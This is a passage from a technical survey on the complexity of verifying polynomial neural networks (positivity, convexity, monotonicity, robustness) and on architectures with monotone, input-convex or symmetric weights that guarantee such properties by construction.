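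Since $p$ is a sum of squares, it is never negative, and it is zero only if every square is zero. The squares before the last are all zero only when each $x_i$ is 1 or −1, which assigns each integer to one of two groups. The last square is then zero only when the groups have equal sums. So $p$ is positive on every real vector exactly when no equal split exists.

For $a=(1,2,3)$ the split is $1+2=3$, and $p(1,1,-1)=0$. For $a=(1,2,4)$ the total, 7, is odd, so no split exists and $p$ is positive everywhere. The lowest value of $p$ among vectors of ones and minus ones is 1, at $(1,1,-1)$. The lowest value over all real vectors is only about 0.14, near $(1.03,\,1.06,\,-0.82)$, so checking only the eight sign patterns would overstate how far $p$ stays above zero.

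This construction concerns strict positivity. *Sums of Separable and Quadratic Polynomials* (2021) adapts it to nonnegativity. It multiplies the first sum by a large number, which keeps all the low points close to vectors of ones and minus ones, and then subtracts a constant. In the small example, $p-0.1$ is never negative for $(1,2,4)$, but for $(1,2,3)$ it is −0.1 at $(1,1,-1)$.

Partition is hard only when the integers have many digits. If they are small, tabulating the reachable sums solves it quickly, so this construction alone does not show that networks with small or heavily rounded weights are hard to check. Ahmadi fills this gap with a reduction from a logic problem, which shows that deciding positivity of quartics is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when all the coefficients are small.

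Hardness also follows directly from the hard quadratic problem. Replacing each non-negative input $x_i$ by $z_i^2$, where $z_i$ is any real number, turns the question of whether $x^TQx$ is ever negative on non-negative inputs into the question of whether $\sum_{ij}Q_{ij}z_i^2z_j^2$ is negative for any real $z$. With a second bilinear layer, the problem is therefore hard even without a restriction on the domain. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, so replacing ReLU with a polynomial gives an exact formula but doesn't make every question about it easy.

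### Convexity and monotonicity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Anyone who knows that a network's output is convex can find its lowest value by moving downhill, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. The output is convex if its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalues at any input. For $x^TQx$ the Hessian is the constant matrix $2Q$, so one eigenvalue calculation is enough to check this. For a quartic, the entries of the Hessian are quadratic functions of the input, so its eigenvalues can change with the input.

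In *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems*, Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010) prove that deciding whether a polynomial of degree 4 is convex is strongly NP-hard, even if every term has degree exactly 4. This answered a question N. Z. Shor posed in 1992. The problem is also hard for higher even degrees, while polynomials of odd degree 3 or higher are never convex.

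The proof starts from a polynomial $b(x;y)$ that is quadratic in $x$ for fixed $y$ and quadratic in $y$ for fixed $x$. Deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative was already known to be strongly NP-hard. The second derivatives of $b$ in the $y$ directions form a matrix $A(x)$ with $b=\tfrac12y^TA(x)y$, so $b$ is never negative exactly when $A(x)$ has no negative eigenvalues for any $x$. But the Hessian of $b$ also contains mixed derivatives in $x$ and $y$, which could make $b$ nonconvex even when it is never negative. The proof therefore adds large multiples of two fixed quartics, one in $x$ alone and one in $y$ alone, whose curvature outweighs the mixed derivatives. At $y=0$ the added terms have no curvature in the $y$ directions, so any negative eigenvalue of $A(x)$ still makes the new polynomial nonconvex. The new polynomial is therefore convex exactly when $b$ is never negative.

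*On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018) proves that testing whether a cubic polynomial is convex on a box is strongly NP-hard, so the difficulty starts one degree lower on a box than on the whole space.

Monotonicity, the claim that raising a given input never lowers the output, becomes hard at the same degree. The derivative of a quadratic with respect to input $i$ is linear, $c_i+2\sum_jQ_{ij}x_j$, and its lowest value on the box where all inputs lie between 0 and 1 is

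$$c_i+2\sum_j\min(Q_{ij},0).$$

For a single bilinear layer, one sum determines whether the output is monotone. For a cubic, *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) proves that the same question is NP-hard. To see why, take any quadratic $q(x)$ and form the cubic $y\,q(x)$ with a new input $y$. Its derivative in $y$ is $q(x)$, so the cubic is nondecreasing in $y$ on the box exactly when $q$ is never negative there, and checking that is the hard problem from before. Checking that a polynomial's derivatives stay within given limits on a box is also NP-hard from degree 3, according to *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2020).

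The same cubic question is easy over all real vectors, even though that domain is much larger than the box. The derivative of a cubic is a quadratic, and after appending the constant 1 to the input, one eigenvalue calculation shows whether a quadratic is ever negative. If the cubic passes this test, the claim also holds on the box, but if it fails, the counterexample may lie outside the box, so the test doesn't settle whether the claim holds there.

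### Sums of squares as certificates

Hard problems often have easy cases, and a sum of squares is the usual way to find them. If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it is never negative, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying out. *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (2021) works through the quartic $p(x)=1+x+3x^2-x^3+x^4$. Let $z=(1,x,x^2)$ and look for a symmetric matrix $A$ with $p=z^TAz$. Matching coefficients fixes every entry except one, because $x^2$ arises both as $x\cdot x$ and as $1\cdot x^2$:

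$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&t\\\tfrac12&3-2t&-\tfrac12\\t&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any $t$ for which $A$ has no negative eigenvalues gives a certificate. With $t=0$,

$$p=\left(1+\tfrac x2\right)^2+\left(x^2-\tfrac x2\right)^2+\tfrac52x^2,$$

and with $t=-1$ two squares are enough, $p=(1+\tfrac x2-x^2)^2+\tfrac{19}4x^2$.

Searching for a matrix with no negative eigenvalues that satisfies a set of linear equations is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves efficiently when the matrix is small. To prove that a polynomial is non-negative on a box, one adds non-negative multiples of expressions that are non-negative there. For instance, $x=x^2+x(1-x)$ proves that $x$ is non-negative between 0 and 1, because both terms are non-negative on that interval. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) describes using sums of squares to certify monotonicity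 over a box, although testing monotonicity is NP-hard in general.

The matrix grows quickly. A polynomial of degree $2d$ in $n$ variables needs one with $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows.

| Inputs | Rows for degree 4 (two bilinear layers) | Rows for degree 8 (three layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4.6 million |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 308,505 | 15.9 billion |

Storing the matrix for a two-layer MNIST network at ordinary double precision would take about 760 gigabytes, before solving anything.

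A polynomial can also be non-negative without being a sum of squares. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that the two notions agree only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. The first explicit example of a gap came some 80 years later from Theodore Motzkin:

$$M(x_1,x_2)=x_1^4x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^4-3x_1^2x_2^2+1.$$

The average of the non-negative numbers $x_1^4x_2^2$, $x_1^2x_2^4$ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, $x_1^2x_2^2$, so $M=x_1^4x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^4+1-3x_1^2x_2^2\ge0$. Now suppose $M$ were a sum of squares of polynomials $q_k$. No $q_k$ could contain $x_1^3$, because the squared coefficients would add up to a positive coefficient for $x_1^6$, which $M$ lacks. The same argument then rules out $x_1^2$, then $x_1$, and the same powers of $x_2$. Each $q_k$ would therefore combine only $1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$,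 so $x_1^2x_2^2$ could come only from squaring $x_1x_2$. Its coefficient in $M$ would then be a sum of squares, which cannot equal −3.

There are two ways to repair the method. One is to multiply by something positive first. Ahmadi, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Disjunctive Sum of Squares*, give the identity

$$(x_1^2+x_2^2)M=(x_1-x_1x_2^2)^2+(x_2-x_1^2x_2)^2+(x_1^3x_2+x_1x_2^3-2x_1x_2)^2.$$

Emil Artin proved that some multiplier of this kind exists for every non-negative polynomial, but the best known bound on the degree is a tower of five exponentials. The choice of multiplier also matters. *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph* (2023) gives a non-negative polynomial in four variables that never becomes a sum of squares, however many times it is multiplied by the squared length of the input.

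The other way, which Ahmadi, Dash and colleagues develop, is to divide the domain and use a separate identity on each part:

$$\begin{aligned}M&=(1-x_1x_2)^2+(x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2^2)^2+2x_1x_2(1-x_1x_2)^2\\&=(1+x_1x_2)^2+(x_1^2x_2+x_1x_2^2)^2-2x_1x_2(1+x_1x_2)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The first line proves $M\ge0$ where $x_1x_2\ge0$, and the second proves it elsewhere. Neither line uses a term of higher degree than $M$. It has been proved that if a polynomial's terms all have the same even degree and it is positive except at the origin, some division of the input space into parts like this works without raising the degree. The matrices therefore keep a fixed size, but the number of parts can grow, and for a two-layer MNIST network even the smallest matrix has 308,505 rows.

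Sums of squares can fail to prove a simple fact about the partition polynomial $p$. It is a sum of squares by construction, so the remaining task is to prove a positive margin by showing that $p-\epsilon$ is a sum of squares for some $\epsilon>0$. *Sum of Squares Basis Pursuit* tested this on 50 random lists of six integers between 1 and 15 with odd totals. A list with an odd total can't be split into two groups with equal sums, yet the method found a margin for only 56% of the lists.

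It provably fails on the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If there were five random numbers for which $x_i^2$ and $x_i^4$ average 1 and each product $x_ix_j$ averages $-\tfrac14$, then $(x_i^2-1)^2$ would average 0 and $(\sum_ix_i)^2$ would average $5-20\cdot\tfrac14=0$, so $p$ would average 0. No such numbers exist, because each would have to be 1 or −1, and the sum of five of those is odd, so it cannot be 0. But one can fill in the remaining averages so that every sum of squares of degree 4 has a non-negative average. Since $p-\epsilon$ would average $-\epsilon$, it is not a sum of squares, so the method cannot reproduce the argument from odd and even numbers.

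### Counting the solutions of an exact robustness check

For a classifier made of polynomials, one can also look for the exact distance from an input to the nearest change of label. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, take an input $\xi$ with label $c$ and a rival label $c'$, and let $B(x)$ be the difference between their scores. The labels tie on the surface $B(x)=0$. At the nearest point of this surface, the line back to $\xi$ is perpendicular to the surface, which gives

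$$x-\xi+\lambda\nabla B(x)=0,\qquad B(x)=0.$$

These are $n+1$ polynomial equations in the $n$ inputs and $\lambda$. Solving them for each rival label and taking the smallest distance gives the exact radius within which the label cannot change. It doesn't matter if a third label scores higher at the point found, because the straight path from $\xi$ to that point would then have crossed a tie between the original label and the third at a shorter distance.

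The equations also hold at points that are not nearest, such as the farthest point of a circle, so a method has to find all the solutions and compare them. The number of solutions for a typical $\xi$, including complex ones, is the Euclidean distance degree (ED degree). It is 2 for a circle, 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse. Alexandr and colleagues use it to measure how much computation an exact check takes, independently of any particular search heuristic.

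For one hidden layer of width $h$ with activation $t^d$ and typical weights, they prove that the ED degree is

$$d\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(d-1)^i,\qquad m=\min(n,h).$$

With squaring, the count is $2m$, which is consistent with quadratics being easy to handle over a ball. With cubing, it is $3(2^m-1)$, which is 45 for $m=4$ and about 3.1 million for $m=20$. Two squaring layers at least as wide as the input give $2(3^n-1)$, which is 118,096 for ten inputs and has 375 digits for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Narrow layers reduce the count, so three inputs with hidden layers of widths 3 and 2 give 36 instead of 52.

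To find the solutions, they use homotopy continuation. The method starts from a simpler system $G$ whose solutions are known and deforms it gradually into the target system $F$:

$$H(z,t)=\gamma(1-t)\,G(z)+t\,F(z),\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

As $t$ rises in small steps, the computer follows each solution, predicting its next position from its current direction and correcting the prediction with Newton's method. With probability one, the random complex number $\gamma$ keeps the paths from colliding. The method then discards the complex solutions and keeps the nearest real one. Most of the computation may go into following paths that end at discarded solutions. For very wide networks with one hidden layer and $n$ inputs, the expected number of real solutions grows at most like $d^{n/2}$, while the number of complex solutions is roughly $d^n$.

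Alexandr and colleagues tested the method on networks with 8 inputs, 6 or 10 hidden neurons, and squaring or cubing as the activation. They trained the networks to misclassify a planted point near each of 80 inputs, and the method correctly certified none of them. On another 80 inputs with no planted point, it found a counterexample for 20% to 60%, depending on the configuration, and certified the rest. Each check took under 0.06 seconds with squaring and about 5 seconds with cubing. The method is exact in principle, but it works in rounded arithmetic and uses a tolerance to decide which solutions count as real. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a certificate relies on the program not having lost a path.

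They also counted solutions for small attention modules without softmax, whose outputs are cubic in the inputs. For two positions with five-dimensional vectors, there are ten input variables, and a typical cubic in ten variables has ED degree 3,069. The modules had far fewer solutions, especially when the matrix that produces the attention scores had low rank:

| Rank of the attention matrix | One output number per position | Two output numbers per position |
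|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 88 | 481 |
| 3 | 183 | 1,034 |
| 4 | 239 | 1,144 |

The most general module of this size reached 1,155. With rank 1 and one output number, the count for two positions stayed at 20 as the vectors grew from three to five dimensions, because such a module depends on only a few directions of its input. This suggests that the computation needed depends more on the number of directions the weights use than on the number of inputs. However, the counts are numerical results for random weights, and the program uses a heuristic to decide when it has found every solution. They cover a single attention layer and a linear readout, with at most ten input variables.

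### What hardness means for one trained network

NP-hardness, like the worst-case results for token sequences, concerns whole families of networks. For a single network with fixed weights, a property either holds or it doesn't. If the network computes a polynomial, quantifier elimination can always determine which in finite time, as Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues point out, whereas claims about token sequences of unlimited length can be undecidable. But quantifier elimination takes time at least exponential in the number of variables, so in practice it handles only very few.

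Trained weights may also have structure that makes the problem easier than the worst case. In the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, only a few eigenvalues of each interaction matrix were far from zero, and a quadratic of fixed rank is easy to minimise over a box. One could therefore split $Q$ into a low-rank part and a remainder, minimise the low-rank part exactly, and bound the remainder by its largest absolute eigenvalue times $\|x\|^2$. On MNIST images $\|x\|^2$ can reach 784, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 in the remainder would loosen the bound by 7.84. The split helps only if the remainder is very small compared with the margin to be proved.

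Hardness matters more when someone chooses the weights deliberately. A designer could pick integers with many digits that split into two groups with equal sums, build the partition network from them, and subtract a small constant. If there is only one such split, the output is negative only near it and its mirror image, and even an auditor with the full formula would have to solve the partition problem to find either. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such weights, although no theorem rules it out.

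As with prompts that leak protected text, a false claim has a short refutation, but a true one may have no short proof. Failing to find a certificate is therefore weak evidence against a claim. In the case of the odd-sum lists, the search failed even though the claim was true and easy to prove. Searching for points where the slope is zero does not avoid this difficulty, since even deciding whether a polynomial of degree 3 or more has such a point is strongly NP-hard, according to *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020).

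An eigenvalue or a norm can still give a loose but sound bound with little computation, and a designer can avoid the hard question by constraining the weights in advance. Alexandr and colleagues tried a mild version of this on a small squaring network. They added a training penalty that pushed its decision boundary towards a pair of straight lines, and the ED degree fell from 4 to 2.

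## Constraining weights so that a property holds by construction

Checking whether a trained cubic network is monotone on a box, or whether a quartic one is convex, is NP-hard. A designer can skip the check by restricting the weights before training so that every network that training can produce has the property. The usual method is to build the network from pieces that have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The property then holds exactly, usually for every real input.

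### Monotonicity from non-negative weights

For vectors $x$ and $y$, $x\le y$ means that every entry of $x$ is at most the matching entry of $y$. A function $f$ is monotone if $x\le y$ implies $f(x)\le f(y)$. A layer $\sigma(Ax+b)$ is monotone if no entry of $A$ is negative and $\sigma$ never decreases. If $x\le y$, then every entry of $A(y-x)$ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so $Ax+b\le Ay+b$, and applying $\sigma$ preserves the order. A chain of such layers is therefore also monotone. The biases can take any value because they cancel in the comparison. If the output should never rise as a particular input increases, the designer feeds in the negative of that input.

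A bilinear layer can be guaranteed monotone only on a smaller domain, because a product of two numbers increases with both only when neither is negative. If the weights and biases are non-negative, then non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightnesses, produce only non-negative intermediate values, so the network is monotone on those inputs whatever its degree.

Monotonicity also lets a finite number of checks prove a claim about every input. Suppose two monotone functions $f$ and $g$ agree at the lowest corner $l$ and the highest corner $h$ of a box. For any $x$ in the box, both $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ lie between $f(l)$ and $f(h)$, so they differ by at most $f(h)-f(l)$.

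### What ReLU rules out

ReLU is convex and nondecreasing. A non-negative sum of convex functions is convex, and so is a nondecreasing convex function applied to a convex one, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights computes only convex functions. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) demonstrates this limit with the monotone function $x+\cos x$, which the constrained ReLU network could not fit because the function's slope repeatedly rises and falls. For the same reason, such a network cannot represent a risk score that climbs and then levels off.

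Some convex monotone functions are out of reach too. Every network $g$ of this kind with two inputs satisfies

$$g(1,1)+g(0,0)\ge g(1,0)+g(0,1).$$

Linear functions satisfy this with equality, and non-negative sums preserve it. ReLU also preserves it because ReLU is nondecreasing and convex, and the values on the left have at least as large a sum as those on the right and are spread at least as widely. But for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so any ReLU network with non-negative weights differs from it by at least $\tfrac14$ at one of those four points.

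### Alternating two activations

The mirror image of ReLU is $\mathrm{ReLU}'(t)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=\min(t,0)$. It is also nondecreasing, but it is flat for positive inputs, where ReLU is flat for negative ones. An activation that levels off on one side is said to saturate there. Combining the two gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}'(\alpha x-\tfrac12)+1\big),$$

which is 0 up to $x=-\tfrac1{2\alpha}$, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from $x=\tfrac1{2\alpha}$ onwards. With a large $\alpha$ it is nearly a step, which is not convex, although it uses no negative weights.

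Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers and non-negative weights can fit any monotone function at any $n$ points if the activations saturate on alternating sides. In their proof, some weights grow without limit, but finite weights are enough when the three layers use ReLU, ReLU′ and ReLU, in that order.

1. For each pair $i<j$, some coordinate $c$ is larger in $p_j$ than in $p_i$, because otherwise monotonicity would give $f(p_j)\le f(p_i)$. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_c-p_{i,c})$ is 0 at $p_i$ and positive at $p_j$.
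2. For each $i$, let $s_i(x)$ be the sum of these neurons over all $j>i$, and form $\min(\lambda s_i(x)-1,\,0)$. This is −1 at $p_i$, and for large enough $\lambda$ it is 0 at every later point. It always lies between −1 and 0.
3. For each $i$, add 1 to the sum of the second-layer neurons numbered below $i$ and apply ReLU. At $p_k$ with $k\ge i$ those neurons are all 0, so the result is 1. At $p_k$ with $k<i$, neuron $k$ contributes −1 and the result is 0.
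4. The output is $f(p_1)$ plus the sum over $i\ge2$ of $f(p_i)-f(p_{i-1})$ times third-layer neuron $i$. At $p_k$ the differences up to $k$ add up to $f(p_k)$.

No weight is negative. If the points form a fine grid, the corner argument bounds the error between them, so these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box as closely as one likes. The depth stays fixed, but the first layer uses up to $n(n-1)/2$ neurons for $n$ points, or 499,500 for 1,000 points. The construction therefore shows that suitable weights exist but isn't a practical way to find them.

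Making every weight non-positive has a surprising effect. Two consecutive layers with non-positive weights satisfy

$$-B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-Ax+b)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(Ax-b),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are non-negative. Four layers with non-positive weights and plain ReLU are therefore equivalent to four layers with non-negative weights and alternating activations, so they can approximate any monotone function, whereas non-negative weights with plain ReLU give only convex ones.

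### The cost of monotone layers

Before ReLU became usable in networks with constrained weights, designers mostly paired non-negative weights with activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Sums of positive terms push sigmoids into their flat ends, where the gradients that drive training almost vanish. In networks 128 neurons wide, Sartor and colleagues measured an average gradient of 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. When they used ReLU with non-negative weights, the gradient instead grew from 3.5 with four layers to 3,311 with ten.

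Their remedy leaves the weight matrix $W$ unconstrained. They split it into its positive entries $W^+$ and its negative entries $W^-$ and compute

$$W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b.$$

The first term never decreases as $x$ grows. The second never decreases either, because it multiplies $\sigma(-x)$, which never increases, by non-positive numbers. The layer is therefore monotone for every $W$. Its average gradient rose from 0.010 with four layers to 1.26 with ten.

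They compared this layer on five standard datasets with other methods that guarantee monotonicity, one of which trains an ordinary network and verifies it afterwards.

| Dataset | Monotone inputs | Verified after training | Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Unconstrained $W$, split by sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS), accuracy | 4 of 13 | 68.8% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
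| Heart disease, accuracy | 2 of 13 | – | 89% | 94% |
| Blog comments, error | 8 of 280 | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Fuel economy, squared error | 3 of 7 | – | 10.31 | 7.34 |

The differences on the two largest classification tasks are tiny, and the old sigmoid network does about as well as any newer method. Every method in the comparison has a guarantee, so the table doesn't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy relative to an unconstrained network.

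In all five datasets, only some inputs have a required direction. The input can be split into $x$, in which the output must be monotone, and $u$, which may affect the output in any way. An unconstrained network turns $u$ into a vector $g(u)$, and a monotone network takes $x$ and $g(u)$ together. When $u$ is fixed, $g(u)$ is constant, so raising $x$ never lowers the output. The guarantee applies only to comparisons between inputs with the same $u$. If a borrower's debt and income rise together and only debt is a monotone input, the score may rise or fall.

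Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, extends monotonicity to credit-risk scores computed from a history of exposures. The network passes each exposure through a learned increasing function, then keeps a weighted average of the results that favours recent ones, along with the highest result so far. Neither number can fall when a past exposure rises, so the score, which is an increasing function of both, cannot fall either.

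Tan also argues that experiments in this field should compare a constrained network with lenders' existing monotone systems, rather than with an unconstrained network as is usual. Those systems already have the guarantee without any neural network, because they compute trailing averages and maxima and feed them to tree models with monotone constraints. On synthetic data, the learned version matched the hand-made one on most tasks. It gained up to 0.019 in AUC (the chance that a risky case scores above a safe one) when the hand-made averages did not forget past data at the right rate. But it reproduced some monotone statistics badly, such as the longest unbroken run above a threshold. This architecture therefore excludes more functions than monotonicity requires, although adding the missing statistic as an extra input fixed each case Tan tried.

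### Certifying a physical system with a monotone network

A monotone network can also be part of a proof about another system. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider systems such as road networks, whose state $x$ changes at each step to $F(x,u)$, where $u$ is a disturbance. They assume that $F$ is monotone, so more traffic now never means less traffic later, and that the unsafe set is upper closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

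In the simplest case, the state is unsafe when any variable exceeds $c$. Suppose one simulator run, started with every variable at $c$ and the largest disturbance, ends with every variable at most $c$. Then any state with every variable at most $c$ leads to another such state, so this one run shows that every trajectory starting from such a state stays safe indefinitely.

When that test fails, a barrier function $B$ can trace a more complicated boundary. It needs three thresholds, $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$, and three conditions:

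- $B\le\gamma$ on every starting state;
- $B\ge\eta$ on every unsafe state;
- if $B(x)\le\delta$, then $B(F(x,u))\le\delta$ for every disturbance $u$.

A trajectory that starts with $B\le\delta$ therefore keeps $B\le\delta$ forever and never reaches the unsafe set. If $B$ is monotone, checking box corners is enough. For the third condition, one divides the states into boxes and checks for each box that if $B(l)\le\delta$ at the lowest corner $l$, then $B(F(h,\bar u))\le\delta$ for the highest corner $h$ and the largest disturbance $\bar u$. For any $x$ in the box with $B(x)\le\delta$, monotonicity gives $B(l)\le B(x)\le\delta$, so the check applies and $B(F(x,u))\le B(F(h,\bar u))\le\delta$.

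Alavi and colleagues train a network to serve as $B$, using a loss that sums the violations at the corners. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the certificate is complete. For an ordinary network, zero loss at finitely many points would not prove anything about the points in between.

Alavi and colleagues' Max-Monotone Network takes the smallest output of several branches. One branch starts from the largest entry of the input, and each of the others starts from the largest of several linear functions with non-negative weights. In each branch, a small monotone network then transforms this maximum. Maxima, minima and non-negative weights all preserve order, so the whole network is monotone. Alavi and colleagues prove that it can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit cube.

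For a model of 13,659 coupled oscillators, the method found a controller and its certificate in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator queries. For a 1,000-segment road, it took 542 seconds and 151,001 queries. A longer look-ahead reduces the number of boxes. In a two-segment road example, the one-step conditions needed 103,000 boxes, while a version that requires $B\le\delta$ over 100 successive steps before drawing a conclusion succeeded with four.

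Given the same 12 hours of computing, neither a network with non-negative weights nor an older monotone design certified either of the two systems used for the comparison. Part of this advantage may come from the benchmarks, because in every large test a state is unsafe when at least one variable exceeds a common threshold, and the branch with the largest entry measures exactly that. An upper-closed unsafe set of a different shape would be a harder test.

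If $F$ is monotone, the certificate proves that the simulated system never enters the unsafe set. The method assumes monotonicity based on physical knowledge and does not test it, so one region where more traffic now leads to less traffic later would invalidate the proof. Training may never reach zero loss even if the system is safe.

### Convexity with free weights from the input

*Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the standard way to make a network's output convex. In the notation of *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026), but with $x$ for the input, each layer computes

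$$z_{k+1}=\sigma(W_kz_k+S_kx+b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is convex and nondecreasing. The matrices $W_k$ between hidden layers must be non-negative, while the matrices $S_k$ from the input are free. The first layer has no $W_k$ term.

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose every entry of $z_k$ is convex in $x$. Then each entry $q$ of $W_kz_k+S_kx+b_k$ is a non-negative sum of convex functions plus a linear function, so $q$ is convex. For the point midway between $x$ and $y$,

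$$\sigma\!\left(q\!\left(\tfrac{x+y}2\right)\right)\le\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{q(x)+q(y)}2\right)\le\tfrac12\big(\sigma(q(x))+\sigma(q(y))\big).$$

The first inequality holds because $\sigma$ is nondecreasing and the second because it is convex. For continuous functions, this midpoint condition is equivalent to convexity.

Without the free connections, a hidden layer could not pass the input on, because the usual way to do this, $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, needs a negative weight. With them, one neuron gives $\max(a_1,a_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2)+a_2$ for any two linear functions of the input, and a second layer takes the maximum of that result and a third linear function $a_3$. Further layers give the maximum of any number of linear functions, and such maxima approximate every convex function on a bounded region.

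If a network should be convex in only some of its inputs, the others can feed an unconstrained network that outputs the main network's biases. *CDiNN* (2021) describes this partially convex variant. As with partial monotonicity, the proof fixes the unconstrained inputs.

The same method works for polynomial networks that square their neurons, because squaring is convex everywhere and increasing on non-negative numbers. If the first layer is free and all later weights and biases are non-negative, every later neuron squares a non-negative convex function. The output is therefore convex at any degree, which avoids the hard problem of checking whether a quartic is convex. The partition polynomial described above doesn't meet this condition, because its second layer squares $x_i^2-1$, which has a negative bias.

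Convexity is mainly useful for optimisation. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) trains such networks to model a system and then searches for the input that minimises a cost, where any local minimum is guaranteed to be global. It also claims that the minimum is unique, which does not follow from convexity alone, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is convex but reaches its minimum at every $x\le0$. Convexity helps less with upper bounds on the output, since the maximum over an $n$-dimensional input box can lie at any of its $2^n$ corners.

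Requiring non-negative weights complicates training. The common procedure sets negative weights to zero after every update, and *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) derives separate initial weights for input-convex networks.

The constraint can also require a larger network. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a small example. Let $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and let the output be

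$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-u+v-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2u+v-\tfrac12).$$

The weight −1 on $u$ breaks the rule. But the first neuron is on only when $v>1+u$, and then the second neuron is on too and adds $2u$, so the total effect of $u$ is still positive. The output equals

$$\max\left(0,\;2u+v-\tfrac12,\;u+2v-\tfrac32\right),$$

which is convex. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no input-convex network with two hidden layers of two neurons can compute it. The function has six linear pieces, so the chain of maxima needs five hidden layers with one neuron each.

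Any convex function that a network with one hidden layer computes can provably also be computed by an input-convex network of the same shape. At a boundary where only one neuron switches, the slope changes in proportion to that neuron's output weight. A negative weight would make the slope fall, which convexity forbids.

### Symmetry as shared weights

If a function's inputs are the members of a set, reordering them should only reorder the outputs in the same way. A function with this property is equivariant, and a function whose output stays the same when the inputs are reordered is invariant.

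Let $M$ be an $n\times n$ matrix that commutes with every permutation matrix, so that $MPx=PMx$ for every reordering $P$ and every $x$. In terms of entries, this means

$$M_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}=M_{ij}$$

for every permutation $\pi$. Some permutation carries any position $i$ to any other, so all diagonal entries are equal. Some permutation also carries any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all off-diagonal entries are equal. Call the off-diagonal value $b$ and the diagonal value $a+b$. Then

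$$M=aI+b\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Output $i$ is $ax_i+b\sum_jx_j$, and every matrix of this form does commute with every permutation. For a linear map the constraint is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

Applying the same activation or adding the same bias to every entry also commutes with reordering. A stack of these layers is equivariant on all real vectors, and summing its outputs gives an invariant function. Attention without position vectors has a similar symmetry. In the one-layer formula with the tables $D$, $S$ and $C$, swapping two earlier tokens only reorders a sum, so the next-token scores stay the same.

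For any symmetry that reorders positions, the condition $M_{g(i)g(j)}=M_{ij}$ must hold for every reordering $g$ in the group. Whenever the group can carry one pair of positions to another, the two pairs must share a weight. The larger the group, the fewer free weights remain:

| Symmetry of a row of 1,024 positions | Free weights in $M$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| Shifts that wrap around the end | 1,024 |
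| All reorderings | 2 |

If shifting a layer's input must shift its output by the same amount, each weight depends only on the difference $i-j$ between its two indices. The layer is then a convolution, which slides one filter along the input. Image networks normally use short filters, which reduces the number of distinct weights further.

Rotating a vector mixes its entries instead of reordering them. The condition $RM=MR$ still gives linear equations for the weights, and the solutions are combinations of a few fixed matrices with shared coefficients. However, elementwise activations can break the symmetry. Rotating $(1,0)$ by a half-turn and then applying ReLU gives $(0,0)$, but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives $(-1,0)$. Networks for such symmetries need activations that commute with rotation, such as rescaling a vector according to its length.

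### How strides, borders and resampling break the symmetry

The proof for convolutions assumes that a shift wraps around the end and that every layer keeps all positions. Real image networks usually violate both assumptions.

**Striding** keeps only every second output to save computation. For example, taking the maximum of each non-overlapping pair of entries turns the row $(1,1,0,0)$ into $(1,0)$, but turns the same row shifted by one, $(0,1,1,0)$, into $(1,1)$. If the network then sums the entries, shifting the picture by one pixel doubles its output. One such step preserves the symmetry only for shifts by an even number of pixels. After five such steps, the guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one offset in 1,024.

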